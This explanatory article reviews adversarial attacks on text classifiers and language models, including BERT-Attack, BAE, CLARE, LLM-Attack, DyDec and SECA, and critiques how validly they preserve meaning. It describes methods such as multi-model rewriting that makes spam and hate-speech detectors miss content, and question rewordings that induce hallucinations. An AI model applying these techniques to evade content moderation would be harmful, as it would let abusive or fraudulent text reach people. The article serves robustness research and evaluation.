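Gap-filling hides one word of the text $x_1 \dots x_n$ and takes the likeliest words for the gap. The score of a candidate $z$ at position $i$ is

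$$p(z \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\ \_\_\,,\ x_{i+1},\dots,x_n).$$

In reconstruction, the attack gives BERT the whole sentence without masking any word and reads its predictions for position $i$, so the score of a candidate $z$ is $p(z \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$. The most likely prediction is usually the word already there, so the attack uses the ones ranked below it. BERT also predicts other words because, in some of its training examples, the word to predict was left visible or replaced with a random word, so copying the input was not always right.

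BERT-Attack uses reconstruction, meaning it leaves the original word in the sentence when BERT predicts replacements. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) give the example "I like the cat" in *BERT-ATTACK*. If "cat" is masked, "dog" fits just as well, so they keep the predictions close to "cat" by leaving it in. Reconstruction also takes less compute, because one run of BERT gives predictions for every position.

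*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) introduces an attack of the same name that uses a masked language model to fill gaps in a text. CLARE, introduced in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), does the same.

Later accounts often confuse the methods. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe BERT-Attack as a gap-filling method. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, say that BERT-Attack fills gaps and BAE reconstructs, the reverse of what the original papers describe. The confusion may have arisen because BERT-Attack does hide words, but only to find which ones matter most to the target model. Like the original papers, the notes in TextAttack's code describe BAE and CLARE as hiding the word they replace.

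### How the three attacks choose a word

Like TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE rank the words in a text and change them one at a time until the predicted label changes. CLARE ranks complete edits instead.

| | BERT-Attack | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Hides each word and measures the fall in the correct label's score | Deletes each word and measures the fall in the correct label's probability | Tries the edits first and ranks them by the damage they do |
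| Candidates | 48 likeliest, by reconstruction | 50 likeliest, by gap-filling | All with a probability above 0.5%, by gap-filling (about 42) |
| Filters | Function words, sentence similarity, antonyms in sentiment tasks | The same, plus part of speech for replacements | Sentence similarity |
| Edits | Replace | Replace, insert | Replace, insert, merge |

The candidate numbers for BERT-Attack and CLARE come from Chiang and Lee's list of the attacks' settings.

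BERT-Attack needs an extra step for rare words because BERT's vocabulary has only about 30,000 entries, and BERT splits words outside it into pieces. With 48 predictions for each piece, a word in two pieces has $48^2 = 2{,}304$ possible replacements. The attack uses BERT to rank these combinations by plausibility and keeps the best.

CLARE uses a small version of RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind as BERT. At each position it considers three edits:

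- Replace fills a gap in place of the word.
- Insert adds a gap after the word and fills it, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend".
- Merge puts a single gap in place of two neighbouring words. In one news article, "cybersecurity chief" could become "chief", "consultant" or "scientist". CLARE merges only words within noun phrases, because this gives more grammatical results.

For each edit, CLARE collects the candidates that are probable enough and keep the text similar enough to the original:

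$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\,z : p(z \mid \text{context}) > k,\ \ \mathrm{sim}(x, x_z) > \ell\,\}.$$

Here $x_z$ is the text with $z$ filled in, and $k$ and $\ell$ are thresholds. CLARE picks the word in $\mathcal{Z}$ for which the target model gives the correct label the lowest probability. It keeps the most damaging of the three edits at each position, then applies these edits, starting with the most damaging, until the model's predicted label changes.

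Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on BERT, using news articles that the model had to sort by topic:

| | Success rate | Words changed | New grammar errors per text | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.17 | 0.76 |

TextFooler made roughly twice as many grammatical errors per changed word as the other two. It made six to eight times as many per text, but it also changed three to four times as many words. These counts include only the errors that LanguageTool found, and LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms, as a test described below shows.

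To test the effect of the probability threshold $k$, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed it and drew 200 random words for each position, while keeping the similarity check. The success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, and new grammar errors rose to 0.71 per text. The similarity check evidently let through many words unrelated to the context. When they removed the similarity check instead, the success rate rose only to 82.4%. Most of the limit on CLARE's word choices therefore comes from the language model, which scores words by how well they fit the context rather than by whether they keep the original meaning.

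Inserting and merging make it harder still to change one linguistic property at a time. In one of CLARE's examples, the target model has to judge how two passages are related. In the first, a woman snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". In the second, she becomes frustrated when the spell doesn't work. CLARE changed the first to "but nothing unexpected happened", and the model's answer went from neutral to contradiction. With the added word, the spell may have worked as expected, so the new answer is at least arguable. In an encyclopedia entry, CLARE replaced "two specific types of SUVs" with "two specific manufacturers of SUVs", and the model reclassified the entry from transport to company.

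Some of its edits are much better. In a description of software testing, a merge turned "without any knowledge" into "without awareness", which hardly changes the meaning.

Similarity scores penalise insertions lightly because every original word remains. On short film reviews, BAE's examples against BERT scored 0.871 for similarity when it could only replace words and 0.917 when it could also insert a word next to each replacement. But people rated the examples with insertions as less natural and recognised the original sentiment less often. Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as evidence that the score is a poor measure of whether an attack keeps the meaning.

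### How "fine acting" became "bad acting"

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, ran BAE on a positive film review in which the critic promises people who get through the slow spots that "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting". BAE changed "fine" to "bad", and BERT's label became negative.

BAE begins by hiding "fine" and scoring words for the gap before "acting". The formula for gap-filling does not contain $x_i$, the word that was there, so if the reviewer had written "bad acting", BERT would have produced the same candidates with the same probabilities. A single list cannot consist of synonyms for both "fine" and "bad", so gap-filling cannot in general preserve meaning, however good the language model is. Although a better model might use "rewarded" to rank praise above criticism here, "bad" only has to be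 among the 50 likeliest words to become a candidate, and people often write about bad acting.

The filters then do little to remove this swap. "Fine" and "bad" are both adjectives, so it passes the part-of-speech check. Only one word in sixteen has changed, so the sentence's similarity score is likely to stay high.

Finally, BAE tests the remaining candidates on the target model. Words such as "good" or "great" would probably leave the review positive, so they are of little use to the attack. "Bad" changes the label because it reverses the meaning, so BAE selects it over the real synonyms.

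Garg and Ramakrishnan knew about this problem: they note that BERT may suggest "bad" for "the food was good", and they offer the similarity check as the remedy. Their appendix also mentions an antonym filter for sentiment tasks, which should have caught "bad". However, the TextAttack implementation their paper links to appears to load checks for part of speech, function words and sentence similarity but none for antonyms, which may be why "bad" was not filtered out.

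The altered review is not a valid adversarial example, because "rewarded with some bad acting" reads as sarcasm and "negative" is the right answer. Even so, BAE changed fewer properties than TextFooler, which turned the same phrase into "recompense with some wondrous acting", with the wrong verb form and a more literary register. BAE's version changes one word and its meaning but keeps the grammar, sentence structure and register. Labelled "negative", it would be a good test of whether a model detects a reversal of meaning, and BERT would have passed.

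BAE sometimes produces ungrammatical text. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, it changed "I love sci-fi and am willing to put up with a lot" to "Me enjoys sci-fi and am hard to put up with a lot". "I" and "me" are both pronouns, so a part-of-speech check allows the swap. BAE also changed the film title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" to "Stupid Teenagers I Died".

Wang and colleagues then tightened the constraints on BAE and TextFooler. Among other things, they protected names and pronouns, raised the similarity threshold and limited the distance between the old and new words in an embedding space. On IMDB, BAE's success rate fell by nearly half, from 67.5% to 36.4%, and TextFooler's fell by less than a quarter, from 98.7% to 76.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that TextFooler lost less because it already limited word distance. BAE's gap-filling has no such limit, so the new constraint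 removed more of its candidates.

Reconstruction ought to do better, because the original word is part of the input. Some of BERT-Attack's replacements are good. In a complaint about a television adaptation, it changed "to make the story more 'horrible'" to "to make the plot more 'horrible'". Others are less good:

- "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it", which suggests that the reviewer recommends the film too much.
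- "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", which makes a stronger claim.

Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the candidates can be antonyms or unrelated words.

Chiang and Lee print candidate lists that show how the two methods differ. For "private" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", the gap-filling list includes "google", "my", "ukrainian" and "baltimore". The reconstruction list includes "personal", "own" and "independent", which are closer in meaning to "private", but also "public". Leaving the word in the input brings in more related words, including opposites.

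### Counting the synonyms

Chiang and Lee then counted how many replacement words were synonyms at all. They started with PWWS, a 2019 attack that takes its candidates from WordNet. WordNet is a database of English that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". For the sense of pushing for something, it lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS combines the synonyms for all senses into one list.

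An analysis of 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a version of BERT that sorts news articles by topic used a program to guess the sense of each original word from its context, then checked which sense the replacement belonged to. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in that sense, 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. In an article about a poisoning, for example, the attack replaced "blood" with "lineage", a synonym in a different sense, so the scientist who had analysed a politician's blood became a scientist "who analyzed his lineage".

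For embeddings and masked language models, they counted candidates instead of final replacements. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in successful attacks on the same news classifier. For each word, they collected 30 candidates from each of three sources: the counter-fitted embedding, gap-filling with BERT, and reconstruction with BERT. They sorted the candidates into five groups, and the table gives the average number in each.

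| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| Gap-filling | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| Reconstruction | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Gap-filling found an average of 0.08 right-sense synonyms per word, so it found none for at least 92% of the words. Reconstruction found none for at least 86%, and the embedding found none for at least 78%. The reconstruction row applies to BERT-Attack, and the gap-filling row applies to BAE and CLARE.

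Antonyms are rare in all three rows, at most about one for every eleven words. But the count covers news articles, where replacing a word with its opposite seldom changes the topic, so it doesn't show that "bad acting" is a fluke. In a film review, the words that decide the label are often adjectives of praise or blame. Most of these have obvious opposites, so a search for replacements that change the label is likely to choose them.

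### What the filters miss

A poor list of candidates would matter less if the constraints removed the bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested the usual constraints separately, starting with the limit on distance between words in the counter-fitted embedding. They measured how well a similarity threshold separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad replacement, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

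| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The threshold is very good at removing antonyms, as expected after counter-fitting. It is poor at removing wrong-sense synonyms, because each word has one vector for all its senses. It is worse than guessing at removing other forms of the same word, because a form like "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than any synonym is. A stricter threshold therefore removes synonyms first and leaves the inflected forms.

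They replaced one to ten words in each article with words of a single kind, then used the same sentence encoder as TextFooler to score how similar the result was to the original. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the average score stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Changing the form of a word lowered the score least. Two encoders trained on human similarity ratings were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, but the one they describe in more detail still could not separate right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms well.

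The last filter was LanguageTool, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used in TFAdjusted. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it found no errors and changed the verbs by a fixed rule, such as turning past tenses into "-ing" forms and third-person verbs into their base forms. This produced text such as "IBM to hires even more new workers". They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text, so it missed more than three quarters of the changed verbs. A few of these verbs may be acceptable in headlines, but most are not.

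A strict similarity limit favours changes of inflection, which the grammar checker often misses. In successful attacks on the news classifier, other forms of the same word made up 5.0% of TextFooler's replacements but 43.2% of TFAdjusted's. Chiang and Lee describe these changes as mostly ungrammatical.

For TextFooler itself, the filters hardly changed the mix of words:

| | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Other forms of the word | Others |
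|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding candidates, before filtering | 0.7% | 3.4% | 5.2% | 90.7% |
| Words that TextFooler used | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 90.9% |

The comparison is approximate, because TextFooler considers 50 neighbours per word and the count covers 30. The filters may also have raised the share of synonyms before the search, which favours damaging words, lowered it again. Either way, TextFooler did not end up with a noticeably higher share of synonyms than it started with, despite the constraints.

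### How bad the "others" are

Around nine in ten candidates fall under "others", which means only that WordNet does not list them as synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word. Chiang and Lee argue that such words are unlikely to preserve the meaning, and their printed lists mostly support this. But they did not ask people to judge these words, and some are acceptable. In the headline about the private space team, one candidate from reconstruction was "announces" in place of "sets". "Second Private Team Announces Launch Date" means nearly the same as the original, although "announce" is not a synonym of "set". BERT-Attack's change from "story" to "plot" would probably count under "others" too.

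The group also includes words that the attacks would never use. The BERT lists contain function words such as "of", "to" and "with", which BERT-Attack and BAE remove before trying any candidates. Some lists also contain the original word, which seems to count under "others" too. The table therefore makes the lists look worse than the ones the attacks choose from.

Comparing the number of synonyms with 30 is also wrong, because a word may have far fewer than 30 synonyms. WordNet lists only one right-sense synonym for "recommend", so the best possible list of 30 would score 1 and still contain 29 other words. Names and numbers, which are common in news, have few synonyms or none. A fairer test would count how many of the available synonyms each method found, or have readers judge every candidate in its sentence.

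The PWWS figures depend little on the "others" category, but they do depend on the program that predicts each word's sense. When it picks the wrong sense, a good synonym counts as a bad one. WordNet also separates senses that a reader might consider the same. An appendix gives a slightly different breakdown of the same 26,600 replacements, without explanation: 16.2% in the right sense, 73.2% in a wrong one and 6.7% under "others". This suggests that the figures are accurate to within a few percentage points at best.

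The opposite error is also possible. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that even a synonym with the right sense may not suit its new sentence. For example, "I highly commend it" is a strange thing to write about a film and is more formal than the original.

The audit therefore shows that few candidates are listed synonyms, but not that nine in ten candidates are bad. The share of acceptable words is higher than the first column suggests, and measuring how much higher would require human judgements. The filter tests are more reliable because they use words whose relation to the original is mostly known, such as antonyms and wrong verb forms. They show that passing the usual checks is weak evidence that a swap kept the meaning or the grammar.

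Even the acceptable "others" would not all change just one property. "Announces" keeps the headline true but changes its meaning, because setting a date and announcing it are different acts.

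## Large language models that rewrite the whole text

A masked language model fills in missing words but cannot follow a request to keep the meaning. A large language model such as GPT-4o can follow instructions in ordinary English, so an attack can ask it for a synonym or a rewrite of the whole text. Researchers were asking for synonyms in 2023, and by 2025 several teams were asking for whole rewrites.

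### LLM-Attack

Wang and colleagues ran BAE on the "fine acting" review to compare it with their own method, LLM-Attack, which they believed was the first attack on text classifiers to use a large language model. Like BERT-Attack, LLM-Attack hides each word in turn to find the ones that most affect the target model's output. For each of these words, it gives the word and the sentence to ChatGLM-Pro, a large language model, and asks for 15 synonyms that would keep the sentence's meaning and grammar. The remaining steps, including the filters, work like those in the older attacks.

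The table compares this attack with the tightened versions of TextFooler and BAE from the previous section, using BERT as the target model. Two people judged examples from all three attacks.

| | Success, short reviews | Success, IMDB | Success, Yelp | People gave the original label | People suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% | 89.1% | 13.0% |
| TextFooler | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
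| BAE | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% | 77.2% | 39.1% |

The raters labeled unaltered reviews correctly 90.2% of the time, so LLM-Attack's examples were almost as clear as the originals. The sample was probably small, though. All the human percentages are multiples of 1/92, which would fit two people rating 46 texts.

BAE changed "fine acting" to "bad acting", whereas LLM-Attack kept "fine acting" and changed "you'll be rewarded" to "you'll be advantaged". Both raters preferred the LLM-Attack version to the other two. It keeps the praise, but a critic would be unlikely to write "you'll be advantaged", and BERT may have failed because of the odd usage. Still, only one word changed, so the source of the failure is clear.

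### Several models rewriting one message

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Dynamic Deceptor, or DyDec, that uses four copies of a language model. The first explains why the target model gave a text its label. The second turns that explanation into instructions for a rewrite, the third writes the new version, and the fourth scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The cycle runs for up to eight rounds. The attack succeeds if the target model mislabels the new version and the similarity score is at least 7 (for GPT-4o) or 6 (for Meta's Llama-3-70B).

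The same two models were also the targets. They had to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political claims, and the attack was meant to make them miss such texts.

| Texts | DyDec's success on GPT-4o | DyDec's success on Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| A second set of spam | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
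| False political claims | 65.5% | 100.0% |

An earlier attack that prompts a model to make fixed kinds of edits, such as typos or synonym swaps, never succeeded on more than 1.2% of the same texts.

Some of DyDec's success seems to come from changing the correct answer. In one printed example, a tweet scores someone out of ten and calls them an insulting name. The rewriting model had instructions to keep the meaning but remove any offensive language, and its version scores "this person" instead. The insult was a large part of what made the tweet offensive, so a classifier that labels the new version inoffensive may well be right. In another example, the original claim is that the congressman David Cicilline "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to Solyndra, a failed solar company. The rewrite says that he "supported" it, which is a different claim and needs its own fact-check.

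Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many of the rewritten hateful and toxic texts seemed less aggressive. They also found that some rewrites of false claims added fictional scenarios and still received high similarity scores.

They tested the successful rewrites on other classifiers, which misclassified between 68% and 100% of them, including all of the hate speech. They take this as evidence that the attack works on unfamiliar models. But if a rewrite has lost its offensive content, every good classifier should change its label, so invalid examples would produce the same result.

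The spam rewrites are harder to judge. One message urged people to phone a free number about an "important customer service announcement". DyDec turned it into a polite notice about changes to billing and a monthly subscription, with the same number. The message is still spam, but its meaning has changed. Sultana and colleagues argue that the similarity required depends on the attacker's goal, and the sender mainly wants a phone call. This standard is looser than the definition used here because it allows a valid example to change the meaning.

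### Rewording questions

Whether a comment is offensive depends partly on its wording, so it is hard to rewrite one thoroughly without changing its label. Factual questions are easier to rewrite because many wordings have the same answer. For example, *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) rewrites "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

Liang and colleagues' method, also called SECA, attacks multiple-choice questions. A small model proposes rewordings, and the program keeps those that make the target model more likely to pick a particular wrong option. A stronger model then checks five conditions. The original and reworded questions must imply each other, and the reworded one must add nothing, omit nothing essential, keep the meaning and have the same answer. The search doesn't check whether the reworded question is coherent, because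 Liang and colleagues assume that a language model following instructions writes coherent text.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, applied SECA and other methods to systems that answer from a supplied passage. The attack may reword the question but not touch the passage. Let $q$ be the original question and $q'$ the new one. $J$ is 1 if a judge model finds the answer faithful to the passage, and $S$ is 1 if it finds that the two questions mean the same. The attack success rate is then

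$$\frac{\text{number of questions with } J(q)=1,\ J(q')=0 \text{ and } S(q,q')=1}{\text{number of questions with } J(q)=1}.$$

Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged both. The targets were five open and five closed-source models, the latter including three versions of GPT-5. The table gives the range of success rates across the closed-source models for SECA and for PAIR, another method in which a model rewrites the question.

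| Passages | PAIR | SECA |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 12.2–24.0% | 16.0–51.1% |
| General topics | 16.0–24.0% | 10.0–40.0% |
| Deliberately false statements | 34.9–50.0% | 46.7–70.3% |

The false passages are the hardest test, because the model has to answer from the passage even though it contradicts the model's own knowledge. On these passages, GPT-5-mini answered 72% of the original questions faithfully, and 22% of SECA's versions. In about 23% of the failures by closed-source models, the model declined to answer, hedged or claimed that the passage lacked the information, rather than inventing an answer. Sharma and colleagues mostly tested smaller models that do not reason at length before answering, and did not establish whether the strongest models fail in the same way.

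On the open models, two word-swapping attacks did much worse than SECA. With the false passages, they succeeded on at most 27.3% of questions, compared with 34.6% to 60.7% for SECA.

### What the checks can and cannot show

A judge model catches changes of meaning that the older filters miss. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence calling a project "a complete success" with one calling it "a complete failure". The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gave the pair a similarity of 0.82 and BERTScore gave it 0.96, while GPT-4o, the judge model, gave it 1 out of 10.

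Sharma and colleagues ran one of the word-swapping attacks on two small models and filtered the results by the similarity of the sentence vectors. With minimum similarities from 0.75 to 0.95, the attack seemed to succeed at least 92% of the time, but after the judge removed the questions whose meaning had changed, at most about 15% remained. Raising the minimum to 0.99 helped, but removing those questions still cut the success rates from 80% to 20% and from 83% to 17%.

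Judges also make mistakes. Two people checked 150 of Sharma and colleagues' examples, and their agreement with the judge about meaning was 0.68 and 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed with each other no better (0.63), so whether two texts mean the same thing is partly a matter of opinion. One person accepted 81.5% of the pairs that the judge accepted as equivalent, and the other accepted 89.3%.

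The share of bad pairs could be higher among the successful attacks, because the search tends to select changes of meaning that the judge misses. One original question is about the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake in Pohang, South Korea, and SECA's version is about the "leading theory" of what triggered it. According to the passage, experts first suspected one fault and later disagreed about the cause. The target model, MiniMax M2.1, replied that it couldn't answer from the passage. That reply is a clear error for the original question but a much smaller one for SECA's version.

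Other teams have run into the same problem. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores to rewrites that were only fragments of the original message. *SPARTA* (2025), which rewords requests to find objects in images, reports that its judge's main weakness was accepting rewrites that people rejected. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tests a stricter rule under which several judge models must all accept a rewording, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. It also asks five people whether the two questions "ask the exact same thing".

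High agreement with people can also be misleading when few examples are bad. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge matched the human ratings 94% of the time, but it found changes of meaning in only five of 2,400 altered texts, so a judge that accepted every text would have disagreed with it only five times.

For fluency, most of these studies rely on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

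$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 30 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens. Sultana and colleagues set a perplexity limit that would wrongly reject 1% of ordinary messages. At least 91% of DyDec's rewrites passed, which shows that few of them were gibberish. However, the test is lenient, because a text fails only if it is stranger than almost every genuine message.

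Because perplexity is an average, one strange token can barely raise it. Suppose a question of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 30, and an attack adds a token to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand. The perplexity rises only to about 35. Sharma and colleagues also tested an attack that only adds up to three tokens to the end of the question, such as a stray "A" after the question mark. It had the lowest perplexity of the five attacks in 13 of 15 comparisons, although few people would end a question that way. Perplexity is also calculated without the original text, so "bad acting" passes as easily as "fine acting".

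Human raters can judge both meaning and fluency, but their judgments depend on what they are shown. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 rewrite personal stories to mislead a classifier that separates true stories from invented ones. Raters read a three-sentence summary of each story and judged whether the rewrite followed realistically from it. Llama's rewrites did as well as the originals. But a short summary leaves out most of the details, so the rewrites could have changed the amount of detail considerably without raters noticing. Researchers use the amount of detail as one of the signs of lying.

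Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of check in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*. They looked for rewordings of exam questions that one model gets wrong but two others still answer as before. If the two other models still give the right answer, the correct answer probably hasn't changed. The accuracy of the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 81% to 71%, while the others lost a few points at most. When the researchers relaxed the requirement that the other models answer as before, the rewordings often drifted from the original meaning.

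### One question and its rewrite

Even a perfect judge would not show why a model failed. Sharma and colleagues give an example about the Speicher Allgemeine, a former grain store in Duisburg. According to the passage, a transport company used the building, whose construction in 1936 changed the technology of concrete silos. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, correctly answered "What was the original purpose of the Speicher Allgemeine?" by saying it was a granary. When SECA reworded the question as "What was the initial intent behind the creation of the Speicher Allgemeine?", the model answered that the intent was to transform silo construction.

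| Property | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice | "original", "purpose" | "initial", "intent" |
| Structure | "of" | "behind the creation of" |
| Length | 9 words | 12 words |
| Register | Plain | Slightly more formal |

The new question is fluent and arguably valid. "Creation" may have led the model to the sentence about construction, or "intent" may have suggested a purpose more ambitious than storing grain. Perhaps a model this small would have changed its answer after almost any rewording. The rewrite makes three replacements. Applying only one or two of them gives six intermediate questions, such as "What was the initial purpose of the Speicher Allgemeine?", which are all readable and easy to test. These tests would still not separate structure from length, because "behind the creation of" changes both.

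The problem is worse with longer texts. In another example, a question about Wyoming farmers who hunted the hawks that ate their chickens shrinks from 45 words in three sentences to 31 words in one. The rewrite replaces "farmers" with "ranchers", "area" with "vicinity", and "happen next" with "subsequent event", and it leaves out that the farmers were worried and worked together. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had used the passage to answer the original question but replied that it could not answer the new version.

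The stray "A" is much easier to interpret because it was the only change to the earthquake question. After the attack added it, a small Llama model continued with a list of lettered options and chose a wrong one. The "A" must have caused the failure, probably because it looks like the start of a multiple-choice list.

None of these studies counts how many properties each rewrite changed, although two come close. Liang and colleagues found that longer rewordings with more varied vocabulary were more likely to produce wrong answers. But length and variety of vocabulary tend to increase together, and other properties may change with them, so this finding does not show which property caused the errors. Pfründer and colleagues measured how much each rewrite changed 30 linguistic features, including the shares of nouns and verbs and several supposed signs of lying, but they did not separate the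 effects of these changes.

Their results also suggest that something other than the requested change may be fooling the classifier. Llama's rewrites made invented stories pass as true 90.6% of the time, but made true stories pass as invented only 4.2% of the time. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that Llama makes generic changes that the classifier associates with truth. If so, much of its success may come simply from having a language model rewrite the story.

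### Testing without a diagnosis

Someone who only wants to know whether a system fails may not need to know which linguistic property caused the failure. If a bank's assistant finds a figure in a company filing when a question is worded one way, but denies the figure is there when the question is reworded, the bank has reason to delay the launch whatever the cause. Rewriting the whole text may also reveal failures that appear only when several properties change at once. Some repairs don't require knowing the cause either. For example, Sharma and colleagues suggest testing defences that put every question into a standard form before the model answers it.

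The tester still needs valid examples, and should not read the success rates as the share of ordinary rewordings that cause errors. With Sharma and colleagues' settings, PAIR can try up to 50 versions of a question, and it succeeds if the model fails on any of them. A model that fails on 2% of harmless rewordings, independently each time, would fail at least once in 50 tries about 64% of the time. Estimating how often real users would see an error requires an average-case test.

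## What human readers notice, and how people themselves change text

Researchers who publish an attack usually have only a few people check its output. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found six earlier papers that tested both whether people still gave the altered text its original label and whether they found it natural, and five of the six used fewer than ten people. Their own survey of 378 people produced results much less favourable to the attacks.

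### A survey of 378 readers

The study had 378 participants, of whom 136 were native or bilingual English speakers. Two hundred came from Prolific, a site for paid surveys, and the rest from LinkedIn and university networks. The texts were film and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, which nine word-swapping attacks had altered to fool a small version of BERT.

Each person first saw five adversarial texts mixed with five unrelated originals. For each text, they labeled it positive or negative, answered a question about grammar, rated how clear the meaning was, and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more adversarial texts, along with the number of words changed in each, and tried to pick out those words. Finally, they compared these four texts with their originals and rated whether each preserved the meaning, with 1 for "no", 2 for "somehow",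 3 for "almost" and 4 for "yes".

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Readers saw new grammar errors | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
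| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% | 1.70 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |

FGA is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, and IGA and PSO also evolve a text over many rounds. The Kuleshov attack, named after its paper's first author, uses a greedy search like TextFooler's.

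Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.1% of the adversarial texts in a different class from the original. But readers also disagreed with the official label for 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks probably account for about 17 percentage points of the 28.1%.

BAE and CLARE introduced the fewest grammar errors but changed the meaning most, as expected of methods that fill gaps in a text. Their texts kept the original label 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. TextFooler kept the label much more often but added errors to half the texts, and its texts still scored only 2.47 for meaning. In this survey, a text only had to keep its label to be valid. In their conference slides, Dyrmishi and colleagues give "I like this movie" as a valid and natural version of "I love this movie", although the praise is weaker.

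When readers knew how many words had been changed, they found 52.4% of them, whereas random picking would have found roughly a quarter. They suspected a computer was involved in 86.8% of the texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest, which is close to the rate for unaltered texts. Suspicion may itself have lowered the clarity ratings, so this doesn't prove that confusing wording made readers suspicious.

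These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary reading. The questionnaire began by explaining that a program had replaced words in some texts, so people were looking for replacements. Readers also suspected a text more, and found its meaning less clear, when the attack had changed more words. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to spread the sample evenly over different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, so over 60% of the answers in the first part concerned texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. These attacks usually change far less of a long review. FGA and IGA never change more than a fifth, so FGA's low suspicion rate may partly reflect its smaller changes.

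The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label. This makes sense if swapping one well-placed word is enough to reverse the meaning of a short review.

### A puzzle in the grammar answers

Readers saw new grammar errors in 40.6% of the adversarial texts when they had the originals beside them, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. Readers may have counted some odd word choices as grammar errors, but the gap also fits Chiang and Lee's finding that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. Native speakers saw new errors in 45.0% of texts, compared with 31.7% for people with limited English.

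Readers' answers about texts shown without their originals are harder to understand. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that, without the originals, readers perceived errors in 53.8% of CLARE's texts and only 23.7% of BERT-Attack's. When the originals were shown alongside, readers perceived errors in 16.4% of CLARE's texts and 55.4% of BERT-Attack's. The researchers were also surprised that readers were more likely to see errors in adversarial texts they took for originals than in texts they thought a computer had altered. They conclude that perceived grammar errors do not explain why a text seems unnatural.

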